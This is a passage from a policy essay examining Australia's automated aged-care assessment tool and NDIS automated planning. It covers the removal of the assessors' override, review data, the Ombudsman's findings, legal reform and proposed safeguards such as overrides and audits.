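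An official still formally makes the decision, but according to internal emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), the official has to follow the method in the Aged Care Rules. An assessor who thinks the funding level is wrong can't change it. Guidance from May 2025 had told assessors they could adjust the result, but HelloCare (2026) reports that the department removed this option at launch without consulting the public.

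The government argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. Consistency is a reasonable aim, since two assessors may rate the same person differently. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* objects that the tool combines 11 clinical tests, each with its own error rate, and that no study shows how well the combination predicts the services people need. If each test had an independent 2 per cent chance of misleading the software, about 20 per cent of assessments would contain at least one such error, though many of these would not change the funding level.

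The disability system is less settled. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for roughly 750,000 people. According to an internal briefing reported by The Guardian (2025), a computer program would generate participants' funding plans and staff would have no discretion to amend them. The agency in charge replied that participants had asked for a simpler and fairer process.

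Parliament passed the law behind these changes in August 2026. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes the automation as handling administrative tasks such as claims and payments. The bill went much further, allowing computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and forming a judgement, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney argue that automating a calculation is like using a calculator, but that a judgement has no single right answer to check the program against (UTS, 2026).

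Automated administrative action has been legal in the NDIS since 27 August 2026, and the new planning method is due to start in April 2027, according to *NDIS changes start today* (2026), by the advocacy group People with Disability Australia. In August the government promised to publish drafts of the eight planning rules later in the year, so nobody outside the government could yet judge how far staff would be allowed to depart from the program's answer.

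### What a review can change

An older person who disagrees with a funding level can ask for an internal review, which may take 90 days. The independent MP Kate Chaney explains in her policy paper *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026) that reviewers cannot make a new decision themselves. They can only reassess the person and enter the information again. For disability plans, the tribunal could only order the agency to repeat the process.

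Entering the facts again helps if the assessor made a mistake, but not if the formula is wrong. Suppose a man with dementia wanders at night, and the assessor records this correctly but the formula gives it too little weight. He will get the same funding level however many times someone enters the facts.

The department later let assessors reopen and edit finished assessments, which experts called a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. An assessor who can change the answers but can't change the result directly has a reason to adjust the answers until the result looks right. The man might then get the care he needs, but his file would no longer describe him accurately, and anyone using such files to check the formula would wrongly conclude that it worked.

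We can learn little from the reviews so far about how often the tool is wrong. Officials told a Senate committee that they had finalised 181 reviews and changed 24 decisions, or 13 per cent. *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, by Liao, gives later figures, in which reviewers had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59 per cent of those they decided. Another 215 people had withdrawn, and 102 had no standing to apply. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, so neither percentage applies to everyone assessed.

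By mid-June 2026 there had been 989 requests for a review, according to HelloCare (2026). The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If it kept up that pace, fewer than one in a hundred people assessed asked for a review.

### Do the five conditions hold?

Voters can learn about a bad home-care decision more easily than they could about a wrong debt under Robodebt. Someone whose health has worsened and whose funding falls knows something is odd, and a trained assessor has often seen it too. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes the petitioner's partner, who has a brain tumour and went from level 3 of 4 under the old program to level 3 of 8 under the new one. First-time applicants have no earlier level to compare with. Many people with disabilities will also be able to compare a new plan with their old one, but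 the planning software has not produced any plans yet.

The harm is also fairly easy to trace. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, defended the tool in parliament in February 2026, after the independent MP Monique Ryan asked whether the reforms were "robo aged care". The petition says officials had warned Rae three days before the launch that assessors would not be able to override the tool. But voters may blame the algorithm for harm it did not cause. The petition also mentions more than 4,800 people who died waiting for care in 2024–25, before the tool came into use, and the long queue for funding is a separate failure.

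Neither issue seems to carry much weight with voters. More than 80 per cent of the 761 people who answered Chaney's survey were uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to help make decisions. But they were residents of a single electorate who chose to respond, and they were asked about discomfort, not how they would vote.

Australians who object to the home-care tool have an alternative to Labor, because the Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored a bill to restore the assessors' override, which the Senate passed in mid-2026. On disability, *NDIS reforms set to become law* (SBS News, 2026) reported that the Coalition was expected to back the government. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that the Senate vote on disability was 28 to 12, with 36 senators not voting, and accuses the absentees of shirking. I wouldn't read much into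 the absences, because senators have little reason to attend when both big parties agree. The agreement matters more, because a voter angry about disability plans gains nothing on this issue by moving from Labor to the Coalition.

The timing also differs. The next federal election is due by May 2028. By then, the home-care tool will have been in use for two and a half years and disability planning for about a year. The government expects to publish an independent review of the home-care tool in the first half of 2027. New rules on who can join the NDIS start in January 2028, and the agency will then reassess existing participants over three years, so most of them will get their result after the election.

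The s × g × d estimate is small for both home care and disability. About 500,000 home-care assessments might take place before the election. If one in five sets funding too low, and each is for a different voter who is still alive, that affects 100,000 people, or 0.55 per cent of a roll of about 18.1 million. I assume that 40 per cent of them would otherwise back Labor, since older voters lean towards the Coalition, and that a quarter of those switch. Labor then loses 0.06 points. If all 500,000 people reacted like those whose funding was set too low, it would lose 0.28 points. For disability, suppose that one voter is affected for each of the 750,000 participants, half of these voters would otherwise back Labor, and a quarter of that half switch. Labor then loses 0.5 points, which is a very high estimate because most participants won't have a new plan by the election. Labor won about 55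 per cent of the two-party vote in 2025, so it could lose all these votes and stay in office.

However, older people have organisations that ministers listen to, and the government made a concession even though no election was near. Before the Senate vote on the override bill, it promised human intervention in "outlier" cases, according to Aged Care Insite (2026). The risk of defeat in the Senate probably influenced the government more than the risk of losing votes at the 2028 election.

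### Who could act on an error, and how soon

| Mechanism | Who can start it | What it could do for home care | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The older person | Correct wrong answers | Up to 90 days |
| Exceptional-circumstances review | Not yet clear | Reconsider some results | Expected from January 2027 |
| Ombudsman | The Ombudsman, with or without a complaint | Expose faults and recommend changes | Reported about six months after starting |
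| Auditor-general | The auditor-general | Check a sample of decisions | Only a potential topic so far |
| Court | Someone affected, with a lawyer | Declare a decision or rule unlawful | Probably years |
| Parliament | Members of either house | Restore the override, reopen old cases | Senate passed a bill in mid-2026 |
| Election | All voters | Remove the government | By May 2028 |

The Ombudsman has done the most to expose the problem. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes the office's report of 26 October, which found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The department said it had run 22,000 live trials in 2023, but the Ombudsman replied that these tested earlier versions of the tool under earlier law. The department had published information about the funding algorithm twenty days before the report, but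 the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result.

The Ombudsman's report is much tougher than the one that helped to protect Robodebt in 2017, and it came out less than a year after the launch. But the Ombudsman again did not test whether the results were right. A panel of clinicians could re-rate 400 randomly chosen cases without seeing the software's answers, and estimate the share that the software rated too low to within about five percentage points. Two clinicians should rate each case, because they will sometimes disagree. The auditor-general could commission this without waiting for a complaint, but the Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged Care Single Assessment System* lists the subject only as a possible audit.

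Nobody outside the government has been able to stop the errors. The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials replace clinically inappropriate results, but the department only "noted" the recommendation. The Senate's bill would do something similar and allow backdated reassessments for people assessed since November 2025, but the government has not let it through the lower house, according to the petition. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee was still calling for an override in late November.

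A court would probably be less useful than it was against Robodebt, because the Aged Care Rules prescribe the funding method. A claimant could argue that the software departs from the rules or that the rules go beyond what the act allows, but not simply that the formula is bad. Terry Carney worried about this kind of case, where a harmful scheme is legal. Punishment is even less likely, because removing an override is a policy choice and there is no evidence that anyone lied about it.

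### Where Australian law stands

The government accepted the royal commission's proposals for a law on automated decisions and a body to audit them, and finished consulting the public in January 2025. In December 2025 it revised its policy on AI in government, but the policy is not legally binding. It also does not cover systems that follow fixed rules, so it would not have applied to Robodebt or the home-care tool. In 2026 the government asked the attorney-general to develop a framework for automated decisions.

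Kate Chaney MP introduced her own bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, let a human override high-risk decisions and give people a fast review. Her earlier policy paper also proposed that agencies publish test results before launch. As a private member's bill, it needs the government's support in the lower house. When the Ombudsman reported seven weeks after the bill was introduced, the health department had still not complied with either of the royal commission's two recommendations.

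The government has moved faster when automation came with savings. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research group at the University of Technology Sydney, sent its objections to the disability bill to a Senate inquiry on 29 May, and the bill became law 83 days later. The bill was part of a package that the government expected to save A$37.8 billion over four years. A general framework, by contrast, has no measurable budget savings and would limit every department.

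Some of the delay may be reasonable. One law has to suit tax returns, visas and disability plans, and a bad definition could slow routine payments. But the government could have put stronger safeguards into the disability bill while it worked on the general law, as parliament did for veterans in 2017. Even a scandal as famous as Robodebt seems to create much more pressure to compensate its victims and punish those responsible than to write rules for software that hasn't hurt anyone yet. The home-care complaints led to a fix within months of reaching the news, but only for home care and, in Chaney's description, only for results that are "clearly incorrect".

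### Matching the mechanism to the system

| Feature of the system | Rely mainly on | What this leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Affects few people | Appeals that can replace the decision | Others with the same error |
| Affects very many people | Tests before launch, class actions | Unusual cases |
| People can see the error | Complaints, an ombudsman, the press | People with nothing to compare |
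| People can't see the error | Random audits | Compensation |
| Victims have money or organisations | Courts, lobbying | Victims outside the organisations |
| Victims are poor or isolated | Public legal services, automatic correction of similar cases | Governments can cut the funding |
| Harm is easy to reverse | Refunds with interest | Delay while people wait |
| Harm is hard to reverse | Outside approval, staff who can override on the spot | Staff who trust the software too much |
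| Starts in stages | Sampling at each stage, with power to halt | Faults that appear only at full scale |
| Starts everywhere at once | A trial beside the old system, a vote in parliament | Later updates |

A general election is worth relying on only if the harm affects many of both parties' voters and appears just before polling day, and a rival promises to end it. The British exam grades met most of these conditions, but the harm did not appear just before an election.

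Home care affects many people, who can see some errors but not others, and only some of them have families and organisations to support them. A man who goes without physiotherapy for 90 days may lose the ability to walk, so refunds are a poor remedy. The first thing to add is therefore assessors who can override the software. Yesil points out that this would not repair the software. It might also cost more, since assessors will tend to be generous to the person in front of them. Regular audits can deal with both problems if assessors have to record their reasons, because auditors can then see where the formula fails and which assessors change nearly everything. A tribunal that can make a new decision would help people whose assessor was wrong or unwilling to help.

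An invented example shows how overrides, audits and appeals work together. Suppose the software underrates the needs of 20,000 people a year. If assessors correct 60 per cent of these errors, 8,000 remain. An audit finds that half of those share one bad rule, and the agency corrects the rule and reopens the cases, which leaves 4,000. If one in ten of these people appeals and wins, 3,600 still have too little care. Appeals alone, at the same rate, would leave 18,000. The order matters too, because assessors can override the software on the day of the visit, while an audit may take a year.

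The easiest check on the disability plans would be for the agency to run the program alongside its human planners on a few thousand cases, publish the differences and explain the large ones. This is possible only before April 2027, and the minister could order it now. Senators may also be able to block some of the planning rules when the government tables them, since either house can normally disallow such rules, but the Coalition would have to turn against a law it backed.

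### Signs that an arrangement is failing

- People keep winning the same argument on review, and the agency changes nothing for others. This happened with the tribunal rulings on Robodebt.
- Many people give up. In Liao's figures, almost as many withdrew their home-care reviews as got a decision.
- Staff almost never override the software, or do so all the time. Almost never may mean that managers discourage it, and all the time means that the software isn't doing its job.
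- The agency cites tests of an earlier version.
- Nobody can say what share of decisions is wrong, including the people who run the system.
- A recommendation is still "ongoing" or "noted" two years later.
- A group that ought to be affected makes no complaints at all.

A parliament or regulator approving a new system can turn some of these signs into conditions of approval. It could require the agency to stop cutting anyone's existing support if assessors reject more than, say, 10 per cent of the system's results in a month, and to restart only after someone outside the agency has checked the cause. The threshold would be arbitrary at first, but the agency would have to start counting how many results assessors reject.
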